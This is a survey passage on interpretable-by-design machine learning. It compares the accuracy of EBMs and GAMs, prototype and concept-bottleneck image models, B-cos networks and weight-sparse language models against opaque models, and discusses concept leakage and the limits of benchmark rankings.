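In an invented example, a hospital uses an EBM to predict whether a patient will return within a month. The constant is −2.0, the patient's age contributes 0.9, and her blood pressure contributes 0.4. Her log-odds are −2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.7, so her probability of returning is 1/(1 + e^0.7), or about 0.33. With the constant alone, it would be 0.12. A doctor can look up both contributions on the model's curves and object if one looks wrong, as doctors did with a pneumonia GAM described in a later section.

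Pairwise terms make this harder. Suppose the model also has a surface for age and blood pressure together, and it contributes −0.3 for this patient. The log-odds fall to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27. The arithmetic is still exact, but the −0.3 belongs to both columns, so there is no longer a single answer to how much her age mattered. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model of hourly bike rentals in which the hour of the day appears in one curve and seven surfaces. A reader has to combine all eight to see what happens to rentals between 8 and 10 in the morning.

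### Which interpretable models predict best

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) say their study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, is the largest comparison of interpretable models so far. They used 216 real data sets from a public collection, 137 with a numerical outcome (regression) and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome (classification). They count 16 methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, although four of these are the same method used on both kinds of task. They tuned each method separately on each data set, with up to 50 trials, and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six so people could still read them.

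In regression, EBMs ranked first. Next came symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks, and polynomial regression with a penalty that removes weak terms. Plain linear regression, single trees and nearest-neighbour prediction came last. When Billa and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, they found no significant difference between EBMs and symbolic regression. This is encouraging for interpretable models, because the formulas were short. The formulas were also short on large data sets, where symbolic regression did relatively worse, and the team suspects that the method favoured short formulas too strongly there.

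In classification, EBMs were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, which treats the columns as independent within each class, was clearly behind. The other models, including logistic regression and small trees, did not rank consistently. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the winner from the number of rows and columns, the balance of the classes and several measures of difficulty, and could not. They still could not when they replaced their main score, which counts only right and wrong answers, with one that rewards accurate probabilities. An analyst with a yes-or-no outcome therefore has to try several models, but often loses little accuracy by choosing the one that is easiest to read.

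The study also measured the extra computation that learning theory predicts small models will need. One of the methods searches for the best possible sparse tree instead of choosing one split at a time. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but training took about 100 times as long. Billa and colleagues limited each final fit to 300 seconds on a single processor core, so the extra time would hardly matter to a bank that refits its model once a year.

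The study had no opaque model for comparison, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable one. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, testing seven kinds of GAM and seven other common models on 20 data sets. Billa and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. They are less satisfied with how Kruschel's group measured interpretability, because decision trees rated low on its criteria.

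### Boosted trees, deep networks and foundation models

For a long time the most accurate models for tables were boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with deep networks on 45 data sets with around 10,000 rows. The tree-based models were still more accurate after extensive tuning. Irrelevant columns reduced the networks' accuracy more, and the networks had trouble with outcomes that change abruptly. At that time, accuracy was a weak reason to choose an opaque network for a table, although boosted trees are opaque as well.

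The ranking of boosted trees above deep networks is now out of date. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 representative data sets, chosen from 1,053 candidates, in about 25 million runs that took some 15 years of computing time. Two recent deep networks, TabM and RealMLP, did as well as boosted trees or better, as did foundation models on small data sets. TabArena is better evidence than the older studies behind Seet and colleagues' claim that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tables.

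A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many other tables. TabPFN, the best known, was trained on millions of artificial data sets. A user gives it a table of past cases along with the new ones, and it outputs predictions in one pass, without training on the user's data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports how quickly the size of table these models can handle has grown. The first TabPFN, from 2022, handled up to 1,000 rows, and a 2025 version handled 10,000. TabPFN-2.5, later that year, handled 50,000 and matched complex combinations of models that had taken four hours to tune.

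In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by mean absolute error on small regression data sets, with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 columns. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, an EBM with four interaction terms 2.26, the boosted-tree program XGBoost 3.30, linear regression 4.33, and a single decision tree 4.78. So the EBM, a GAM with only four interactions, beat XGBoost, a standard opaque model, on average and came fairly close to TabPFN. But GAMs differ a great deal, and an older kind with the same four interactions averaged 4.65, worse than linear regression.

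Jia and colleagues fitted TabPFN to each data set, used a post-hoc method to find which combinations of columns it relied on, and gave the most frequent combinations to the EBM. Breiman had used his forest in much the same way in 2001. The explanation of TabPFN only had to be good enough to suggest interactions, because the EBM then learned their effects from the data.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so actual errors are more useful. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports them for six data sets. The table below covers two of these, hourly bike rentals and diabetes (70,692 people). The bike score is the root-mean-square error, where lower is better, and the diabetes score is the AUC. Koike's own model is a GAM made of 15 surfaces, each restricted to a single smooth hump or dip. The last row gives the better of XGBoost and a five-layer network on each data set.

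| Model | What a reader has to inspect for bikes | Error for bikes | AUC for diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 13 weights | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM without pairs | 13 curves | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Koike's restricted GAM | 15 simple surfaces | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs | 13 curves and up to 65 surfaces | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| Better of the two opaque models | no readable parts | 40.6 | 0.824 |

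On the diabetes data, logistic regression did as well as the opaque models, XGBoost and the network, and all the models in the table scored within 0.007 of each other. Survey answers about health and habits leave much about the disease unexplained, so this is the kind of noisy problem on which Rudin expects simple models to do well.

For bike rentals, linear regression had three and a half times the error of the best opaque model. Fitting a curve to each column reduced the error, but it was still almost two and a half times as large as the opaque model's. It stayed high because a single curve for the hour has to average two patterns. On working days, rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours, and on days off they rise to one broad peak around midday. Adding surfaces for pairs of columns removed most of the excess error, though the EBM's error was still about a fifth larger than that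 of the best opaque model.

With default settings, a single decision tree had an error of 58.6 on the bike data, lower than that of Koike's GAM or the EBM without pairs. But default settings usually let a tree keep splitting until it fits the training data almost perfectly, which would take thousands of leaves for more than 17,000 hours of rentals. A tree small enough to read would probably have done worse.

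The two data sets are fairly typical. *Interpretability-by-Design* compares XGBoost with a GAM without pairwise interactions on 24 data sets. XGBoost was more accurate on 12 of the 14 regression data sets but on only 5 of the 10 classification data sets, where the outcomes are yes or no. Interactions matter in many regression problems, so a GAM that leaves them out often loses accuracy there.

### Clinical prediction

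Medicine has the longest record of such comparisons, because doctors have used logistic regression to predict risk for decades. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) covers 71 studies with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and methods such as trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. It sorts the comparisons by risk of bias, which can arise, for example, when a model is tested on data that influenced its training.

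In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. In the 137 with a high risk, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 on the log-odds scale of the AUC. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, machine learning would then have one of about 0.85, a worthwhile improvement. Since this lead appeared only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias, much of it was probably an artefact.

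The review doesn't prove that the two approaches are equally good. It estimated a difference of zero in logit AUC, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, the average for machine learning could plausibly be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83. The review also put single trees in the same category as neural networks, so a gain from one method could have cancelled a loss from another. The median study had only 1,250 patients, and in samples that small, the estimation error that Dziugaite and colleagues describe can favour simple models. The review also predates TabPFN, a model designed for small tables. It is good evidence that hospitals had little reason to give up logistic regression in 2019, but weaker evidence about today's best models.

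### Networks that claim to be interpretable at no cost

Several groups have tried to avoid the choice by building networks for tables that are as accurate as opaque ones and also explain themselves. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another model. For each row x, the hypernetwork writes a separate linear model, and the prediction for a numerical outcome is

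w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + …

A rejected borrower could therefore see a list of weights, as with a scorecard, but the list would apply only to that borrower.

On 35 classification data sets, the hypernetwork's average rank by AUC did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary network with nearly the same architecture or that of CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. It ranked significantly better than logistic regression and single trees. A non-significant difference in ranks does not prove equal accuracy, but there is no sign of a large loss. Kadra and colleagues call the explanations a "free lunch", but they did not compare the hypernetwork with an EBM, the interpretable model most likely to match it.

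A reader learns less from the displayed weights than from those of a linear model, because any function can be written in this form if the weights may change with the inputs. For example, a model that outputs x² can be written as w(x)·x with w(x) = x, so at x = 3 the displayed weight is 3 and the contribution is 9. A reader who treats 3 as an ordinary regression weight will expect an output of 12 at x = 4, but the output is 16 because the weight is now 4. The reader would have to understand the hypernetwork, which is an ordinary deep network, to know how the weights change.

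The weights could still be useful if one applicant's linear model also worked for similar applicants. Kadra and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two inputs, on which the full model made no mistakes. A single row's linear model correctly classified 84 percent of its nearest neighbours when they took 10 neighbours from each class, and 77 percent when they took 200. They also scored the weights as explanations on artificial data. On a faithfulness measure where 1 is best, the weights scored 0.99 when the true relationship was linear and 0.62 when it was not. Kernel SHAP, a post-hoc method based on Shapley values, scored 0.98 and 0.97 in the same two cases when applied to an ordinary network. Over all 15 combinations of measure and data set, the two methods had the best score equally often. The hypernetwork is best understood as a network with fast, built-in feature attribution, and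 it is not interpretable by design in the way a small linear model is.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) presents XNNTab, which trains a small network and then a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a few active features. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To give each feature a meaning, a separate program finds a short rule, such as "age at most 26 and at most 12 on the education scale", that describes the training cases that activate the feature strongly.

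On the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, XNNTab was right 82.3 percent of the time, XGBoost 84.3 percent and logistic regression 81.5 percent. On a data set of bank customers who may leave, XNNTab was right 86.1 percent of the time, XGBoost 85.4 percent and a single tree 83.6 percent. Trailing XGBoost by two points on one data set and leading it by less than one on the other is a respectable result. But two data sets are very few, the Adult test used only the six numerical columns, and the comparison again left out an EBM.

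Elhadri and colleagues' claim that the model is fully interpretable is hard to accept. The weighted sum is exact, but the rules are labels that another method attached to the features afterwards. Most of the rules for the more common Adult features cover between 60 and 80 percent of the training cases that strongly activate the feature, and one rule for the bank data covers only 23 percent. The paper's example of a high earner is a 48-year-old who works 60 hours a week. Nine features are active for this person, and three have labels that are false for him, such as "age at most 24 and at most 31 hours a week". These three features changed the result only slightly, but a loan officer who read the labels as reasons would tell him that being under 25 counted against him.

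Wentworth's objection to trusting labels applies to XNNTab, because its labels refer to hidden quantities that the network learned. Under the usual distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, XNNTab combines a readable last step with a post-hoc explanation of everything before it.

KernelICL, a method by Miftachov and colleagues, makes only the last step of a foundation model readable. It replaces the final layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. For example, if three of the 10 past borrowers most similar to an applicant defaulted, the simplest version would predict a 30 percent risk of default. Miftachov and colleagues report accuracy on a par with existing foundation models on 55 data sets. They acknowledge that the complexity has moved into the way the network measures similarity. A loan officer can look up the 10 borrowers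 but can't see why the network rates them as similar, and it may rate two people with similar records as very different.

### What average ranks hide

Most of these comparisons end in an average rank or a similar measure, which can mislead because it ignores the size of the differences between models. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.001 of AUC on nine data sets and loses by 0.10 on the tenth. Model A has the better average rank, 1.1 against 1.9, though most people would prefer B. *Position* (2026), a paper on evidence for state-of-the-art claims, explains that TabArena's leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win about ten comparisons out of eleven, but it doesn't show whether the typical win is large enough to matter to a bank.

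Rankings also depend on tuning. An earlier study found that the neural GAM in Billa and colleagues' comparison could beat EBMs. Billa and colleagues trace the difference to a setting that had stopped the EBMs from using any pairs. Conversely, Koike ran XGBoost with default settings, and *Interpretability-by-Design* tuned none of its models, so both may understate what opaque models can do. According to *Position*, a key finding of TabArena is that seeing a model's full potential requires combining several tuned versions of it. Combining versions affects the readability of some models more than others. Averaging the log-odds of five EBMs gives another GAM, with averaged curves and perhaps more surfaces, while averaging five small trees gives a small forest, which is much harder to read than any one of them.

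The choice of data sets matters just as much. Jia and colleagues' small tables suit TabPFN, which does well with few rows, and may also suit EBMs, because few columns allow few interactions. Billa and colleagues dropped artificial data sets because many came from physics equations and would have favoured methods that search for formulas. Both choices are reasonable, but each changes which method does best.

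Of the things a rank leaves out, the size of the interpretable model matters most to this debate. The EBM with pairs in Koike's comparison could use five surfaces per column, which gives the figure of 65 in the table. Koike argues that such models are interpretable in name only, because their curves are jagged, their surfaces are irregular, and a practitioner cannot check them against what is known about the subject. EBMs often use fewer surfaces, and in the 24 data sets of *Interpretability-by-Design* they used about 15 on average.

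Even a moderate number of surfaces can be hard to read. In a small online study for the same paper, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects bike rentals. They got 34 percent right with a GAM's curve and heat maps, and 54 percent right with a model that draws separate curves for different conditions, such as working days and days off. Machine learning experts did no better than others with the heat maps. The study's organisers had designed the model with separate curves, and they did not vary the order of the tasks or the data sets, so practice may explain part of the difference. The low score for heat maps is still a reason not to call a model interpretable just because its parts can be plotted. The model with separate curves was also somewhat less accurate than EBMs with pairs, which beat it on 11 of the 24 data sets and lost on one.

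Margot and Luta (2021), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-Based Algorithms*, proposed scoring trees and rule lists by a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1. Predictivity measures how much better the model does than a trivial guess. Stability is the overlap between the rules the method learns from two different samples. Simplicity compares the total length of the rules with that of the shortest competitor. Including stability is a good idea, because even a short tree is a poor guide to the world if changing a few rows of data changes it completely.

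However, the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose one method scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 on the three measures and another scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, the second method scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.50. If predictivity gets 80 percent of the weight and the others 10 percent each, the first scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.60. Counting accuracy as part of interpretability also hides the trade-off between the two, since a long, accurate rule list can get the same total as a short, inaccurate one. An analyst choosing between them learns more from the three separate scores.

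## Image recognition models that are interpretable by design

Each column of a data table usually has a fixed meaning, but a pixel in a photograph does not. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the number at a given position may describe part of a wing in one photograph and part of a leaf in the next. If a bird moves slightly to the left, nearly all the numbers change, although the species is the same. A linear model gives each pixel the same weight in every photograph, and a small tree can test only a handful of pixels, so neither can represent a curved beak that may appear anywhere in the picture.

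An accurate model therefore has to compute its own features by combining pixels into edges, textures and parts. A classical model can then use those features to classify the image. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large vision network that learned its features from unlabeled images. A linear classifier using those features correctly classified 89.8 percent of the photographs in iNaturalist 2021, a difficult collection of plant and animal species. But the classifier's inputs are hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers, so although it is linear, it is not decomposable in Lipton's sense. A later section covers attempts to work out what such numbers represent in ordinary networks.

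For photographs, the practical alternative to an ordinary network is one designed so that people can understand some of its steps. Most of the evidence comes from two data sets, CUB and ImageNet. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, along with attributes such as wing colour, and ImageNet covers 1,000 classes of objects and animals.

### Prototypes, concepts and aligned weights

ProtoPNet compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, describes how it classifies a bird.

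1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of 128 to 512 numbers at each position.
2. Each species has 10 prototypes, which are lists of the same length. The model computes the squared distance d between each prototype and each of the 49 positions and converts it to a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest of the 49 similarities.
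4. A weighted sum of these similarities gives each species its score.

During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so a reader can look at it. They also push the weights between prototypes and other species towards zero, so a species' score depends mostly on its own ten prototypes. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity to a prototype of the species' head was 6.5, and the similarity to a prototype of its wing was 4.4.

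A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, called concepts, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary networks by giving one layer a single unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. Their model for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, uses 112 concepts. Its last step is logistic regression, an older interpretable model, with the concepts as inputs. A birdwatcher who notices that the model has got the beak wrong can correct that value and see how the prediction changes. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

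The two halves can learn separately or together. In the sequential version, the concept predictor learns only from the concept labels, and the last step then learns from the concept predictor's outputs. In the joint version, the concept predictor also learns from errors in predicting the species.

B-cos networks keep the usual layers but change what each unit computes. An ordinary unit's weighted sum equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight and input vectors and θ is the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fixed the length of the weights at 1 and made the angle matter more:

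B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2 and an input of length 10, a well-aligned unit (cos θ = 0.9) outputs 8.1 instead of 9, while a poorly aligned one (cos θ = 0.3) outputs 0.9 instead of 3. A unit can therefore give a large output only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input, and training turns the weights towards patterns typical of the right class.

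Each layer in effect multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x), so the network's output for an image x is W(x)x. The convolutional versions have no constant terms, so the pixels' contributions to each class score add up exactly to that score.

Networks built from the standard unit max(0, x) also reduce exactly to one linear map per image, plus a constant, but people can rarely make sense of that map. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows that a B-cos network's linear map has weights that, displayed as a colour picture, resemble the object in the photograph.

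### How much accuracy the structure costs

The table compares each design with an ordinary network that has the same base architecture, on the same data. All figures are percent correct.

| Design | Base network | Data | Interpretable | Ordinary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | CUB, cropped | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-121 | CUB, cropped | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
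| ProtoPNet | ResNet-152 | CUB, cropped | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | Inception-v3 | CUB | 80.1 | 82.5 | −2.4 |
| Concept bottleneck, sequential | Inception-v3 | CUB | 75.7 | 82.5 | −6.8 |
| B-cos, short training | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9 | 76.1 | −0.2 |
| B-cos, long training | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 80.2 | 82.3 | −2.1 |
| B-cos, long training | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 77.5 | 82.5 | −5.0 |

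ProtoPNet's prototype structure reduced accuracy only slightly, by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the six base networks that Chen and colleagues tried. The best competitor in their paper, which had a different architecture, was further ahead. On uncropped photographs it scored 86.5 percent, compared with 80.8 percent for three ProtoPNets combined and 72.7 to 75.7 percent for single ones. A comparison that sometimes appears, between about 80 percent for ProtoPNet and 89 percent for the best network of 2018, suggests a much larger loss than 0.8 points, but the 89 percent figure is not in Chen and colleagues' paper.

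Combining three ProtoPNets on cropped photographs raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, close to that of the best ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues argue that the combination is as interpretable as a single model because it is still a sum of similarities. But it has 6,000 prototypes, compared with 2,000 in a single model, and combining ordinary networks usually improves their accuracy too.

Koh and colleagues call their bottleneck models competitive, but the sequential version made 39 percent more mistakes than the ordinary network. The joint version lost less accuracy, although it used concept labels that the ordinary network did not receive. When Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network without a bottleneck to predict the same labels as an extra task, it reached 83.8 percent accuracy, 3.7 points above the joint version.

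The joint model lost no accuracy on knee X-rays. It graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 with a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network and 0.425 for one trained with the concept labels. Radiologists assign the grade using the same ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A bottleneck reduces accuracy little when the named concepts contain nearly everything that determines the answer, and 112 attributes may not be enough to distinguish 200 bird species.

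How much accuracy B-cos networks lose depends heavily on the base network. Among vision transformers, the smallest lost 10.3 points and the largest 0.7, and adding four convolutional layers at the start reduced the largest model's loss to 0.1. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the five-point loss on ConvNeXt may be partly due to a training recipe that its designers had tuned for the ordinary version. When they compare B-cos networks with ordinary networks that they trained without constant terms, most of the losses become gains. This comparison helps explain the loss, but an ordinary network built for accuracy would keep those terms.

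Varying the exponent B shows the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 percent but made the explanations better at picking out the relevant part of the image.

### Readable layers on pretrained networks

By 2026, researchers were adding interpretable layers to large pretrained networks. These networks had raised the standard for accuracy. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) reports 89.5 percent accuracy on CUB for a simple classifier that uses the summary vector of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

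*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) leaves DINOv2 unchanged and adds a small network that turns its description of each image patch into a set of feature maps. The model keeps 50 features and assigns exactly five to each species, whose score is the sum of those five. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four features, and the model tells them apart by the fifth. For Brewer's blackbird, this feature responds to the beak, which ornithologists also use. The paper reports higher accuracy than a linear classifier on the same DINOv2 network. A person can check which five features a species has, which would be impractical with hundreds of weights, but the features have no names, so someone still has to work out what they respond to.

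Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) simplify the prototype approach in *OPAL*. Their model reserves a few feature maps for each class, makes all the maps compete at every position of the grid, and scores a class by the strongest position in each of its maps. They report that it consistently beats ordinary networks with the same convolutional base on five data sets, including CUB. Each map represents a fixed direction in the model's internal space rather than a patch of a training photograph, as in ProtoPNet, so the model shows where it found evidence but has no stored example to compare it with.

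*AnyBottle* (2026) claims that its concept bottleneck model matches or exceeds an opaque network on six data sets without any hand-labelled concepts. The model selects its concepts from features learned by a sparse autoencoder, and on five of the six data sets it needs 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the same features. With hand-labelled concepts, people at least know that a unit was trained to represent "curved beak", but they lose that assurance here because nobody specified the concepts in advance.

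The best B-cos result in the table, 80.2 percent on ImageNet, is no longer close to the top. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) reports 85.6 percent for a prototype classifier on a large version of DINOv3, but DINOv3 was trained on far more images, so the two results are not directly comparable. More recent work has also applied the B-cos design to image generation, in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), and to graph data, in *B-cos GNNs* (2026).

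The claims about accuracy come from the models' own developers, but they all indicate that a readable final layer need not reduce accuracy much once the features are good. The readable part of each model is also small. In DINO-QPM, for instance, a person can follow the sum of five features, but nearly all the computation happens in a pretrained network that is as opaque as before.

### What a match or a highlighted region means

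ProtoPNet may match two patches for reasons a person would not recognise, because it measures similarity between lists of numbers and its training does not require those numbers to agree with human judgement. A reader who sees the match will naturally assume otherwise. Zimmermann and colleagues cite earlier studies on this point and call the interpretability of prototype models deceiving. Two wings could match because of their colour, their pattern or something in the lighting, and a reader cannot tell which from the displayed patches. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a separate method for explaining what ProtoPNet's prototypes represent. The method is useful, but it adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was meant to be interpretable without one.

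The location of a match can mislead too. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that each grid position in a standard network draws on most or all of the image, not just the small area it seems to correspond to. A prototype that appears to match a wing may therefore depend partly on the head or the background. For the same reason, Carretero and colleagues' statement that the highlighted patch is the exact evidence for a class holds for the grid position but not for the pixels underneath. Earlier work described by Zimmermann and colleagues found that transformers such as DINOv2 can even store information about the whole image at positions that cover empty background.

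B-cos networks avoid this problem by tracing contributions all the way back to the pixels. Böhle and colleagues tested these explanations by arranging nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the right photograph. A B-cos ResNet-50's own explanations scored 90.2 percent, where chance would be 11 percent. Integrated gradients, a common post-hoc method, scored about 27 percent on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57.5 percent on the B-cos version. The difference is large, although the test only measures whether an explanation locates the right photograph, which is a fairly modest requirement.

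Some B-cos networks classified images in a way that made their explanations hard to read. They used the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges in every photograph, but a person could learn little from them about why an image was labelled "dog". Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets so that training no longer rewarded strongly negative scores.

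A B-cos explanation holds for only one photograph because W(x) changes with x, just as the hypernetwork's weights hold for only one row of a table. The explanation still shows which pixels mattered and in what colours, because training pushes the weights to resemble the object.

### Concept leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what their names express. For example, a model might give "red wing" a score of 0.95 for one red-winged species and 0.85 for another. A reader would take both scores to mean yes, but the model's last step can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation then lists "red wing" when the real reason is something else about the bird.

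Saralajew and colleagues found signs that this matters a great deal on CUB. They trained classifiers only on the attributes that human annotators had marked for each photograph, not on the photographs themselves, and the best classifier identified 37.5 percent of the birds. Concept bottleneck models routinely exceed 70 percent. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and a network can detect finer shades of an attribute than yes or no. This means 37.5 percent is not a strict limit, but the gap is still large enough to be a concern.

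The usual training labels make leakage easier. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets that label. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time. A model that matches the majority-vote labels 95 percent of the time is probably predicting some attributes that aren't visible in the photograph, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden. It can do this by recognising the species first and inferring the attributes from it, although the bottleneck was meant to make it identify the attributes first.

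Some models also base their predictions on information that their concept scores don't show. Concept embedding models, a later variant, pass a list of numbers for each concept to the last step. One of them identified species with 76.9 percent accuracy, but a linear classifier given only its concept scores reached 69.7 percent. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept referred to, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Someone reading the scores would have had almost no sign that the body part was blurred, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases.

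An obvious fix is to round every score to yes or no. For the joint bottleneck trained on annotations of individual photographs, a linear classifier identified the species from the scores with 57.2 percent accuracy before rounding and 52.1 percent after. With species-level labels, rounding made almost no difference, because the yes and no answers alone are enough to identify the species.

Limiting how much of the photograph each score can depend on had a much larger effect. In the models below, the concept predictor learned only from species-level concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores.

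| Area behind each local feature | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 72.1% | 95.8% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 42.8% | 90.4% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 32.0% | 84.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 15.9% | 76.2% |

With patches of 33 pixels, the scores contained about as much information about species as the human annotations did, but accuracy was 29 points lower. Some of that drop may be due to the base network, which changed along with the patch size. Joint training, which lets species errors adjust the concept predictor, raised species accuracy from 42.8 to 55.0 percent but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent. This is hard to reconcile with Koh and colleagues' finding of little trade-off between the two, although they used a standard network and weighted the concepts differently in training.

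A model that uses small patches can still rely on the wrong part of the bird. Concept scores peaked near the correct place 80 percent of the time for the head but only 18 percent for the body, because the species can be identified from the head and determines every label. Training on annotations of individual photographs lowered the figure for the head to 59 percent and raised the figure for the body to 46 percent, but the figures for tails and legs remained below 10 percent. This training also reduced species accuracy to 25.2 percent.

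Leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, because good predictions may need the extra information. Saralajew and colleagues accept this as long as people know where the information comes from. The greater risk is to corrections. If the score for "curved beak" partly tracks the species, a birdwatcher who changes it after looking at the beak gives the last step a number that means something different from the scores it was trained on. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, and the gains in Koh and colleagues' simulations suggest that corrections can still help.

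## Language models that are interpretable by design

A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next in a text. No classical interpretable model does this well for open-ended text. The simplest candidate is a table of how often each token has followed each possible context. Anyone can read a single row, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table based on the previous two tokens needs 10 billion rows. A table based on the previous five needs 10²⁵, nearly all for sequences that nobody has ever written. Linear models and small trees have the same difficulty with text as with photographs, because the word that determines what comes next may be three tokens back or three hundred, and its meaning depends on the words around it.

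Researchers measure how much interpretability reduces performance by comparing interpretable language models with ordinary ones. The most common measure is loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 percent, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15 percent. Researchers also compare scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and the amount of computation, or compute, that each kind of model needs to reach the same loss. A small gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in compute. For example, if loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, a model whose loss is 5 percent higher than another's needs about 2.7 times as much compute to catch up.

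### Transformers with few connections

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons process each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron reads every entry in the list. One hypothesis is that dense models squeeze the work of a much larger, tidier network into too few neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated computations.

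Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this by removing most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one weight in 1,000 left. A neuron that would normally have 2,048 inputs then had only a handful. They left one part dense, a table of how each token affects the probability of the next. It has about 4 million entries, but its meaning is simple, and it stores common pairs that the neurons would otherwise have to store.

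A model with relatively few connections can still have millions of them, so Gao and colleagues looked for the small part, or circuit, that carries out one behaviour. They wrote 20 tasks in which the next token has two possible values, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string, and pruned the model separately for each task.

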